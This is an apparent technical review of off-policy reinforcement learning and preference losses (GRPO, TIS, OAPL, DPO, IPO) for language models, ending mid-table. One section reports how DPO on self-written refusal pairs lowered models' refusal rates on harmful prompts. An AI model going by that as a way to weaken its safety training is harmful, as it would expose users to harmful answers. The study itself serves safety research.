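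However, the logs showed no clipping in any of the 21 baseline runs with a lagging sampler. The training library, verl, can compare the policy with the probabilities that the sampler recorded or with probabilities that the trainer recomputes at the start of each update. Pan had used the recomputed probabilities and taken one optimiser step per batch, so verl was comparing the policy with itself. Every ratio was therefore 1, and the supposed PPO runs were actually GRPO with no correction for stale samples.

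At an interval of 96, these uncorrected runs peaked at 73–74% accuracy and ended at 11.4%, 28.0% and 9.9%. The TIS runs, which used the sampler's recorded probabilities, ended at 76.4%, 78.1% and 78.5%. Just before the refresh, the average log-ratio of sampler to policy reached 7 to 9 per token in the uncorrected runs. The policy therefore gave a typical sampled token less than a thousandth of the sampler's probability, but REINFORCE still gave these tokens full weight.

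At an interval of 64, uncorrected GRPO did not collapse and ended at 74–78% accuracy, compared with 76–81% for TIS. At an interval of 96, accuracy fell only after update 80, so a refresh at update 64 may have replaced the old data before it could cause a collapse.

The second error was in the launch script, which overwrote the training data order setting whenever TIS was on. Three TIS runs that Pan had labelled as different therefore used the same order. At an interval of 64, all nine runs of SAN and its variants had finished ahead of all six baseline runs. With the intended data orders, the average lead over TIS shrank to 0.9 percentage points, and TIS was ahead on one of the three orders.

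The third error affected a separate single-GPU program that trained on responses 32 updates old. While its queue filled, it trained on the same 48 responses for the first 33 updates, although the recorded age of the data looked correct. All four TIS runs later fell to almost zero reward. With a new batch for every update, TIS reached 68.4% and 67.2% accuracy, and SAN reached 75.4% and 77.0%. SAN kept an advantage in this program, possibly because of the higher learning rate, the lack of a KL penalty or other differences between the two programs.

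The fourth error was that the code for SAN's variants did not match the formulas. This did not change the scores, but differences between the variants no longer had a single explanation.

Pan's results show that TIS can prevent a collapse that uncorrected GRPO suffers. None of the runs had a working clip, so the results don't show how well one would have performed. The runs were also short, used one small model, and measured only accuracy and reward. In longer training with data 256 updates old, Zheng and colleagues found that neither TOPR nor CISPO, which caps importance ratios like TIS, kept a 3B model stable.

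### OAPL with lags of hundreds of updates

Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on mathematics, giving the sampler new parameters every 50 updates. They compared it with a version of GRPO that used importance weights and a sampler at most one update behind. OAPL trained on much older data but had higher accuracy on problems from three 2025 competitions, AIME, HMMT and BRUMO. It also learned steadily when the sampler received new parameters only every 100 updates.

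The two methods trained at different lags, so this is a comparison of two complete training systems. It shows that good results don't require fresh data, but it doesn't separate the effect of the squared loss from the effect of infrequent refreshes.

Ritter and colleagues tested longer lags on programming problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote eight solutions to each training problem, and they removed the problems it never solved. They trained the model on the rest for about 400 updates without refreshing the sampler. The resulting model then wrote new solutions to 4,000 problems, and they trained it on those solutions for four more passes.

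On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the model trained with OAPL matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder, a public model that other developers trained from the same base with a variant of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 training responses and DeepCoder about 650,000, or about 580,000 if responses with a lower length limit are counted as half. The accuracy comparison is less certain than the saving in samples, because Ritter and colleagues chose the best of four OAPL checkpoints by benchmark score and measured a lower score for DeepCoder than the 60.6% its developers reported.

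Entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs, collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL in the mathematics runs. Ritter and colleagues attribute the difference to OAPL's infrequent refreshes and its penalty for moving away from the sampler. Variety should help most when a model can try a problem several times. On mathematics, OAPL improved pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, over the base model for values of k from 1 to 256, and its average pass@k was higher than GRPO's.

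*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that entropy drops sharply in off-policy training and that responses with negative advantages dominate the gradient. In its GRPO experiments, entropy fell faster as the data became staler, so old data do not preserve variety by themselves. The choice of loss therefore affects whether a model keeps several ways of answering, and a single-answer accuracy score can miss this. None of the experiments with OAPL, M2PO or SAN tested behaviour such as honesty or refusing harmful requests.

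### Pessimism as an explanation

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, argue that losses like OAPL work because the policy they train towards is more cautious than their derivation suggests. Let A(y) be the value that replaces r − V̂ in OAPL's loss, averaged over the other responses that might be in the group, and let ρ(y) = π(y|x)/μ(y|x) for the whole response. A resting point satisfies

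$$\log\rho(y)+\tau\rho(y)=A(y)/\beta$$

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If τ = 0, the solution is the usual exponential formula. A positive τ limits how much any response can gain. For A/β = 5, the response becomes 148 times as likely as under the sampler if τ = 0, but only 3.7 times as likely if τ = 1. A negative τ increases the gain and makes the solution very sensitive to errors in A.

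The baseline determines the sign of τ, which is positive if the sampler's average of exp(A/β) is above 1 and negative if it is below 1. OAPL's formula for the baseline, V̂, makes this average 1 within every group. But V̂ varies between groups, and averaging A over the groups before taking the exponential gives a number below 1. With finite groups, the formula therefore produces a negative τ and an unstable target.

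In practice, Ritter and colleagues used one value of β to compute V̂ and another to weight the log-ratio. Sakhi and colleagues explain that computing V̂ with a larger β lowers it towards the mean reward, which makes τ positive again and the method cautious.

They propose lowering the baseline further, to the mean reward minus β. This combines the asymmetric baseline of AsymRE with a squared penalty for leaving the sampler, and it guarantees that τ is at least 1. In the two-response example with β = 1, the resting point is p = 0.731 with the exact constant, 0.714 with the mean reward and 0.622 with the lower baseline. The lower baseline makes the policy more cautious, so it gives the better response less often than is optimal under the regularised objective.

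Sakhi and colleagues tested the proposal by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with groups of four responses. At a lag of 32 updates, OAPL lost entropy and accuracy when β was small, while the lower baseline kept training stable at β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The lower baseline also gave higher accuracy and steadier entropy at lags of up to 256 updates. These results support the claim that the original formula is fragile. However, the OAPL runs used the same β in both places, so the experiment doesn't show that the lower baseline beats OAPL as Ritter and colleagues ran it.

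### Whether short delays matter

Hu and colleagues found little harm from lags of up to three model versions. They analysed 365,120 responses from mathematics training with DORA and two other systems, one of them synchronous. Responses from the current version were correct 58.9% of the time, and those from the previous version 55.6%. But the older responses tended to be longer, with a median of 1,495 tokens compared with 1,015, because hard problems take longer to answer and so their responses arrive later. Among problems of similar difficulty, the 3.3-point gap shrank to at most 0.62 points.

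This control is weaker than it looks, because Hu and colleagues sorted the problems by pass rate, the same quantity they then compared. If both groups in the "hard" category must have pass rates below 25%, a large gap can't appear there even if old checkpoints write worse answers. A better argument is that the policy's pass rate rose by 0.113 points per step, so a checkpoint three steps old should be only about 0.34 points worse.

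Both figures concern the quality of the training responses, and good responses can still give a bad update if the policy has changed since they were generated. Hu and colleagues' reward curves show the effect on training more directly. Over 100 steps with a 32B model, runs with a maximum lag of one or three versions stayed close to synchronous training, although learning was moderately slower with three. Each step contained 16 parameter updates, so a lag of three versions meant at least 48 updates.

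Other runs failed at shorter lags. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with GRPO. Synchronous training was stable, but runs with lags of 8, 16 and 32 updates collapsed at around steps 220, 150 and 130. Successive gradients are nearly perpendicular in synchronous training, but before each collapse they began to point in similar directions, so errors could accumulate across updates. Yang and colleagues ran experiments with a 30B model. With a lag of eight, its benchmark score reached about 0.34 and then fell to 0.14, while with a lag of one it stayed near 0.30.

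With a lag of eight, the small model appeared to train normally for more than 200 steps, so a short trial can miss the problem. The safe lag also seems to depend on the model and the training settings, since DORA tolerated a much longer one. Within a single set-up, the timing of collapse can be very regular. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), runs that differed only in their random seed had nearly identical reward curves and then collapsed in the same batch of responses.

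## Preference losses on fresh pairs and on fixed pairs

Preference losses replace the numerical reward with a comparison between responses. These responses can come from a fixed dataset (offline training) or be sampled fresh from the current policy (online training). In online training, a preference or reward model usually picks the better response. On fresh pairs, the IPO loss has the same expected gradient as a policy-gradient method whose reward is the chance that a response is preferred to another from the current policy. On fixed pairs, IPO trains the policy to produce responses that are preferred to those from the dataset's source. Fresh pairs have given better results in most experiments, though not for every starting model.

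### One family of losses

Take a pair in which y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one, and write ρ for the difference between their log-ratios:

$$\rho=\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, show that DPO, IPO (Identity Preference Optimisation) and SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) all minimise the average of f(βρ), where f is a convex function. The functions come from binary classification, with the policy as a classifier that predicts which response won. (SLiC originally also had a supervised term, which this form leaves out.)

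The last column of the table applies each loss to the two-response example with β = 1. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which one response beats another with probability σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where σ is the logistic function and t is the first response's reward minus the second's. With a reward of 1 for A and 0 for the other response, A wins 73.1% of comparisons.

| Loss | f(t) | Push on a pair, −f′(t) | Final p |
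|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−t)) | 1/(1 + e^t) | 0.731 |
| IPO | (t − ½)² | 1 − 2t | 0.558 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − t) | 1 below t = 1, then 0 | 0.731 |

SLiC matches DPO here only by coincidence, since it gives 0.731 whenever A wins more than half the time. If A always wins, the DPO loss has no minimum and p goes to 1, while the IPO loss has its minimum at p = 0.622.

The gradient on a single pair is

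$$\beta f'(\beta\rho)\left[\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\right]$$

A policy that starts at the reference model has ρ = 0 on every pair. The slope f′(0) is −½ for DPO and −1 for IPO and SLiC, so the first gradient has the same direction for all three, regardless of where the pairs came from. As ρ grows, DPO keeps increasing it but more and more weakly, SLiC eventually stops, and IPO eventually starts to decrease it. Tang and colleagues still found similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model after tuning β for each loss.

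### Online IPO as self-play

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that IPO has a second agreement, which holds at every policy but only on fresh pairs.

Draw two responses, y and y′, independently from a sampler μ, and let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that y wins. Averaging IPO's loss over who wins and dividing by β² gives, up to a constant,

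$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(\rho(y,y')-\frac{P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12}{\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

This is a squared-error loss like REBEL's, with a preference probability in place of a difference in rewards. To differentiate it, hold μ fixed. Swapping y and y′ reverses the sign of both the error and the difference in scores, so the two responses contribute equally, and the gradient is

$$-\frac4\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\left(P(y\succ\mu)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}-c\right)\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right]$$

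P(y ≻ μ) is the win rate of y against the sampler, and c is the average of the two terms before it. The update is therefore the same as AGRO's, with the win rate as the reward.

On fresh pairs, c drops out, as it does in AGRO. This leaves the gradient of the regularised objective whose reward is the win rate against the current policy. Calandriello and colleagues identify this with self-play in a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy and receives its win rate, minus β times its own KL divergence from the reference model, plus β times its opponent's divergence. In self-play, each update improves the policy against a frozen copy of itself. The expected updates from IPO and self-play are proportional, but their noise can differ because IPO adjusts the probabilities of both responses in a pair.

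A policy is at rest under IPO if

$$\pi(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{P(y\succ\mu)/\beta}$$

With fixed pairs, μ is the policy that generated the dataset, and the formula gives the best response to that policy. With fresh pairs, μ is π itself, and the point where training stops changing π is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

Training on fresh pairs and training on fixed pairs can produce very different policies. Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and the reference model gives all three equally often. With fresh pairs, the stationary point is the policy that gives all three equally often. Now suppose a fixed dataset contains 80% A, 10% B and 10% C. With β = 0.1, IPO learns to give C 94% of the time, because C usually beats A, the most common response in the dataset. A policy that always gives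 B would beat this one 85% of the time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, point out this weakness of offline IPO and train on fresh pairs in rounds instead.

### How far the result extends to online DPO

For DPO, the expected gradient on fresh pairs is

$$-2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(P(y\succ\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\left[\sigma(\beta\rho(y,y'))\right]\right)\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right]$$

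In online DPO, the reward is again the win rate against the current policy, but the pull towards the reference model is different. Near the reference model, σ(t) is about ½ + t/4, so online DPO behaves like self-play with a quarter of the penalty. This may be why Calandriello and colleagues got their best results with β = 1 for online IPO and β = 5 for online DPO, although they tried only five values. Further away, σ flattens, so the pull stays bounded, while a KL penalty's pull keeps growing.

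The resting points differ too. In the two-response example, online IPO settles at p = 0.558 and online DPO at 0.731. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses, the equilibrium of the game is a resting point of online DPO only if each response wins half the time. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, online DPO has a resting point at π\*, the optimum of the regularised objective for the underlying reward, and so does offline DPO with any sampler.

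Online DPO shares π\* with the regularised objective but has a different gradient. The logistic function compresses large differences in reward, so DPO gives pairs with such differences too little weight. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyses a sampler that compensates for this. It adds pairs in which one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference model and the other from a version pulled back towards it. These pairs restore the missing weight, and online DPO then approximates the regularised objective. The remaining error can be large if rewards vary widely or the policy fits them badly.

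In summarisation experiments with a 770-million-parameter model, Calandriello and colleagues found that a judge model preferred online IPO's summaries to online DPO's 60.8% of the time. Both losses also did much better online than offline. They note that this test favours online training, because the starting model had already learned to summarise and could sample good summaries from the beginning.

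### Gaps in the data and limits of the policy

Fixed pairs keep their original weights as the policy changes, so a comparison that has become important may be rare or absent.

If some responses never appear in the dataset, DPO's loss, like AGRO's, does not limit their probability. Calandriello and colleagues show that a policy can put almost all its probability on such responses and still minimize the loss. With fresh pairs, these responses would enter the comparisons as soon as the policy began to produce them.

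Even a dataset that contains every response can lead to a bad result if the policy cannot represent π\*. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 0, and the reference model produces them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and β = 0.1. The policy has one parameter, θ, which sets β times the responses' log-ratios to 0, θ and 2θ, up to a shared constant. Relative to the reference model, the policy therefore cannot favour B over A without favouring C over B by the same amount.

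Nearly all informative pairs from the reference model compare A with B. Offline DPO fits these pairs with θ = 0.79, and the resulting policy gives C 99% of the time. It scores −0.37 on the regularised objective, below the reference model's 0.49. With online DPO, C appears in more comparisons as its probability rises, and θ stays lower because C loses to B. Training settles at θ = 0.14, where the policy gives B 71% of the time and scores 0.68.

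The improvement depends on new, accurate judgements. A reward model with the same one-parameter form, fitted to the original pairs, would also have θ = 0.79 and rate C highest. If this model labelled the fresh pairs, online DPO would end at the same bad policy as offline DPO.

Shi and colleagues prove general results of this kind by constructing examples. They compare DPO with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to the pairs and then optimises the policy for its rewards. If the reward model and the policy have the same limitations, RLHF and offline DPO do equally well given unlimited data, and online DPO with true preferences sometimes does better than both. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent π\*, RLHF is at least as good as DPO. In one such example, online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with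 the compensating sampler.

### Why online training won in 2024

By 2024, several comparisons had found that online methods beat offline ones, although both start from the same human preferences. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested five explanations for the gap in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*.

Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, on four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They relabelled every pair with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. They trained the offline policy directly on these pairs. For the online policy, they trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same pairs and used it to label fresh samples. They compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the starting model, and considered a wider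 range of settings for offline training. Online training generally achieved higher win rates at the same divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets.

The first explanation for online training's advantage was that it covers more varied responses. The test was to train a new policy offline on every pair saved from an online run, with the same labels. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. In random order, the result was little better than ordinary offline training on three of the datasets, and close to online training on the chat dataset. Mild shuffling did not hurt performance. The ordered and shuffled runs used identical responses and labels, so neither coverage nor better labels can explain the gap between them. The runs differed in whether the policy was still likely to generate each pair when it trained on it.

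The second explanation was that the offline responses were too poor. To test this, Tang and colleagues generated a new dataset with the final online policies and labelled it with the large preference model. Offline training on these much better responses improved the starting model only slightly. In theory, offline IPO should improve on the policy that generated the data, but this result assumes that the data cover every possible response.

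The third explanation was partly right. The smaller preference model classified pairs more accurately than a policy of the same size used as a classifier. But a policy's classification accuracy did not predict the quality of its responses. Online policies classified the original pairs at around chance level or below, yet generated better responses than offline policies that classified 60–70% of pairs correctly.

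The last two explanations were that the contrastive form of the loss caused the gap and that larger policies would close it, but the gap remained with a non-contrastive loss and with larger policies. Using responses close to what the starting model would write did help offline training.

The models were small by current standards. The preference model also had an advantage because it could read both responses together. The shuffling test is the strongest evidence, since it holds the labels fixed.

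### Refreshing the pairs now and then

Online training doesn't need new samples at every update. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied the number of updates between refreshes of the sampler. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the responses before training, so any disadvantage of offline training comes from the samples growing stale, not from another model or a person having written them.

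For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair had a random correct answer and a random wrong one. For open-ended requests, a reward model scored the responses, and each pair had the highest-scoring response and the lowest-scoring one. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two tests of instruction following, AlpacaEval (judged by GPT-4) and Arena-Hard (judged by GPT-4o).

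| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

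On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update, and online DPO matched GRPO. On open-ended requests, an interval of 100 updates was too unstable to use. Intervals of 5 and 10 kept most of the benefit, though the Arena-Hard score was clearly lower at 10.

Higher scores came with other changes in behaviour. On open-ended requests, responses grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing checkpoints. On mathematics, entropy fell sharply with GRPO and with both online and semi-online DPO. Online DPO on open-ended requests alone also lowered MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

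### When fixed pairs work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that whether fresh or fixed pairs work better depends on the model (*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*). Their fixed pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by many models, and their fresh pairs came from the model being trained. The same preference model labelled both. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one round of DPO.

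| Model | Before training | Fixed pairs | Fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B (supervised fine-tuning only) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

In the first round, fresh pairs gave Llama three times the gain of fixed pairs, but gave Zephyr less than half the gain. Fresh pairs did better for Zephyr in the second round. The version of Zephyr already trained on fixed pairs reached a win rate of 23.8% after another round of fixed pairs and 33.3% after a round of fresh pairs. Llama did best with fresh pairs in both rounds, reaching 44.5%. Phi-2's results never moved by more than two points in a round, so they are weak evidence for either kind of pair.

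Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model has not yet learned what the judge prefers and benefits from varied responses. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it benefits more from high-quality responses, which it can now write itself. On this account, Zephyr began in the first stage and moved to the second after one round of training on fixed pairs, while Llama began in the second because it had received much more post-training.

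Assigning stages after seeing which data worked better would be circular, so Sun and colleagues propose a separate test. It estimates whether the dataset or the policy's own output is closer to the text that the judge's preferences imply. They also report supporting results from experiments with Qwen and Pythia models and with SLiC.

The result is compatible with the gap Tang and colleagues found. Fresh pairs contain only responses the model generates, so if all of them are poor, there is little to learn from. Foreign pairs can supply better responses that the model is unlikely to generate at first. The models in the two previous sets of experiments could already do their tasks reasonably well.

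### Gains without new information

When a reward model trained on the original pairs labels the fresh ones, online training gets no new human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) examines how it can still do better than training on the fixed pairs. Fitting a reward model can only lose information about human preferences, and sampling from the policy cannot restore it.

The paper proves that under ideal conditions, the extra stage makes no difference. Any policy implies a reward for each response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. If the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy, and both stages of RLHF find their exact optimum, RLHF produces the policy that best fits the preference data, which offline training finds directly. The same holds for DPO with a reference model if the policy can represent the solutions involved.

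Experiments with Pythia models contradicted this prediction. The policy and reward model started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same comparisons of summaries. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o rated the trained model's summaries above human ones 49.7% of the time after offline DPO and 56.1% after online DPO with the same number of updates. A second pass over the fixed pairs reached only 52.2%, while offline DPO followed by a round of online DPO reached 59.3%.

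The paper rules out several simple explanations. Both kinds of training used the same loss and the same form of regularisation. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely helped, so the fresh samples did not seem to work by making the optimisation easier. The reward models judged unseen pairs more accurately than policies used as judges, even when the pairs resembled the training data, but that difference itself needs explaining.

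The best-supported explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. A simple reward function takes less data to learn than a good policy. RLHF first learns such a function and then searches only among policies that are optimal for it, while offline training has to search among all policies with the same data.

Shi and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument. A reward model only has to score the finished text, but DPO has to adjust the probability of each token according to everything that might follow it. They construct a task with two-token responses in which only k of d features affect part of the reward. With n comparisons, the error in the learned reward can be on the order of k log(d)/n for a reward model, but is at least on the order of d/n for DPO. Ignoring constants, these are about 69/n and 1,000/n when d = 1,000 and k = 10.

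Achieving the smaller error requires a computationally intensive search over sets of features. A faster method guarantees only an error of √(k log(d)/n), and DPO's lower bound applies only when n is at least about d². In that range, the faster method's guarantee is weaker than d/n, so the theorem does not show that the faster method has an advantage.

A simpler reward function also cannot explain the result of the shuffling test. Both runs used the same responses, labeled by the same preference model, yet the policy did worse on most datasets when it was trained on the pairs out of order.

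## DPO on pairs written by other models

DPO's loss depends only on how much larger the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is under the policy than under the reference model. The loss can therefore fall while both responses become less likely and the policy shifts probability to a third response that nobody has judged. This can happen no matter who wrote the pairs. If one author wrote the chosen responses and another wrote the rejected ones, the policy can also lower the loss by imitating the first author and avoiding the second, whether or not it learns the intended preference.

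### How the chosen response can lose probability

In this example, a policy has one parameter, t, and three possible responses. The logits are t for the chosen response, 0 for the rejected one and 3t for a third response that is in no pair. The reference model has t = 0, and β = 1. The margin is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, which here equals t.

| t | Margin | DPO loss | Chosen | Rejected | Third response |
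|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.98 |

Every gradient step raises t, because the loss falls as t grows. But each unit of t adds 1 to the logit of the chosen response and 3 to the logit of the third response. The chosen response's probability therefore falls almost to zero, even though the loss improves at every step.

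If the third response is better than the other two, this does no harm. If it is worse, the fixed dataset can't correct the mistake, but fresh sampling would soon draw the third response. At t = 1 the policy produces it 84% of the time, so about 98% of fresh pairs include it. If a judge always ranks the chosen response first and the third response last, online DPO settles near t = −0.36, with probabilities of 0.34, 0.49 and 0.17. A single parameter can't make the chosen response dominant, but training now halves the probability of the third response instead of nearly tripling it.

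Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive the general condition. Write g_w and g_l for the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, so the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w|x)\propto\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l|x)\propto g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2$$

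The first change minus the second is ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the margin grows. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². In the example, g_w is −1/3 and g_l is −4/3 at t = 0, so the log-probability of the chosen response changes by 1/9 − 4/9 = −1/3, and that of the rejected response by 4/9 − 16/9 = −4/3.

Yuan and colleagues call this coupling "gradient entanglement". It can also make both responses more likely if the rejected response has the smaller score. In safety training, a harmful response could then become more common while the loss falls.

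### Pairs that are too similar

Entanglement is strongest when the two responses resemble each other. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the chosen and rejected responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response became more likely. When both responses continued with the same word, "sentiment", the chosen response became less likely, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. DPO raises the probability of each shared word after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative". The model treats these two contexts as similar, so the second update counteracts the first and can outweigh it.

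*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while training lowers the loss. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest test, a model had to say in one token whether it agreed with a statement. They trained three models with DPO, each time on a single prompt. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never".

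This happens because of the vectors that turn a model's internal state into logits. Each token has one such vector, and a DPO step raises the logits of tokens whose vectors align with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so subtracting the second from the first removes most of what makes "No" a denial, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

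For longer responses, Razin and colleagues propose the CHES score, a similarity measure. H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The score is H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖², which has the same form as the entanglement condition, with internal states in place of gradients. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more on sets with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these falls.

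The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses per unsafe prompt. A judge model ranked refusals above other answers, and a reward model broke ties. Both models already refused most of the prompts, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO on these self-written pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, but it lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts.

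Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented this. So did using human-labeled pairs from a varied group of other models. With the pairs from other models, the chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not fall. Whether a model wrote the pairs itself therefore does not, on its own, determine whether training on them is harmful.

The self-written pairs were also on-policy only at the start, since each model wrote them before training and they were never replaced. Once a model began to comply, fresh pairs would have contained its harmful answers, and the judge would have ranked those answers below refusals. The experiment did not include a comparison with fresh pairs.

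### Four pairings in mathematics

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) compares self-written text with text from other sources, both as the chosen response and as the rejected one. The title refers to three effects of DPO: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing rejected responses, and probability disperses to responses that appear in no pair. In a small network with ten possible responses, the chosen ones first became more likely and later less likely, while those in no pair gained probability. These effects were mildest when both the chosen and the rejected responses started with a high probability, as self-written ones do.

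Yan and colleagues explain the effects using the loss's derivatives with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The derivative for the rejected response is π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) times as large as the one for the chosen response, so it dominates once the rejected response is rare. This overstates the imbalance, because training adjusts the model's parameters and not the probabilities directly. In the parameter gradient, the gradients of the two log-probabilities have equal and opposite weights, and Yan and colleagues also find in their appendix that the token-level gradients have the same scale. Entanglement is a better explanation for a fall in the chosen response's probability.

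Their larger experiment trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics. The table gives the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

| Author of chosen response | Author of rejected response | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3% | 44.5% |
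| Dataset solutions | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Both models did best when Baichuan2-33B wrote both responses in each pair. Only the 33B model was then training on its own text, while the 13B model made its largest gain on responses from a larger model in the same family. The 13B model gave those responses a lower probability than the 33B model did, but a higher one than it gave the dataset's solutions or Qwen's answers. The best setting is therefore more accurately described as one model writing both responses than as the policy writing them.

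For both models, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell only on the pairs that Baichuan2-33B had written, and those pairs gave the best results. The fall was small, from −0.360 to −0.363 per token for the 33B model, and evidently harmless. On the other three sets the log-probability rose, so displacement can't explain why the mixed pairs worked worse.

### Safety training with seven sources of pairs

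The most direct evidence on safety comes from *More is Less* by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025). They took six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and fine-tuned each with supervised learning on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then trained each model with DPO on pairs for 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, varying only where the pairs came from.

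In three of the seven settings, a response was labeled chosen or rejected according to who wrote it. The policy wrote every rejected response, and the chosen response came from SafeRLHF, GPT-4o or a larger open model. (Variants of the Alpaca model wrote the SafeRLHF responses, and people picked the chosen ones.) In two other settings, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool written by six or eleven models, including the policy. The sixth setting used SafeRLHF's original pairs with their human labels. In the last, the policy wrote several responses and a reward model picked the best and worst.

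To measure safety, Wang and colleagues gave each trained model the first 100 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Model | SafeRLHF chosen, own rejected | GPT-4o chosen, own rejected | Larger model chosen, own rejected | Pool of six | Pool of eleven | Original human-labelled pairs | Both own |
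|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
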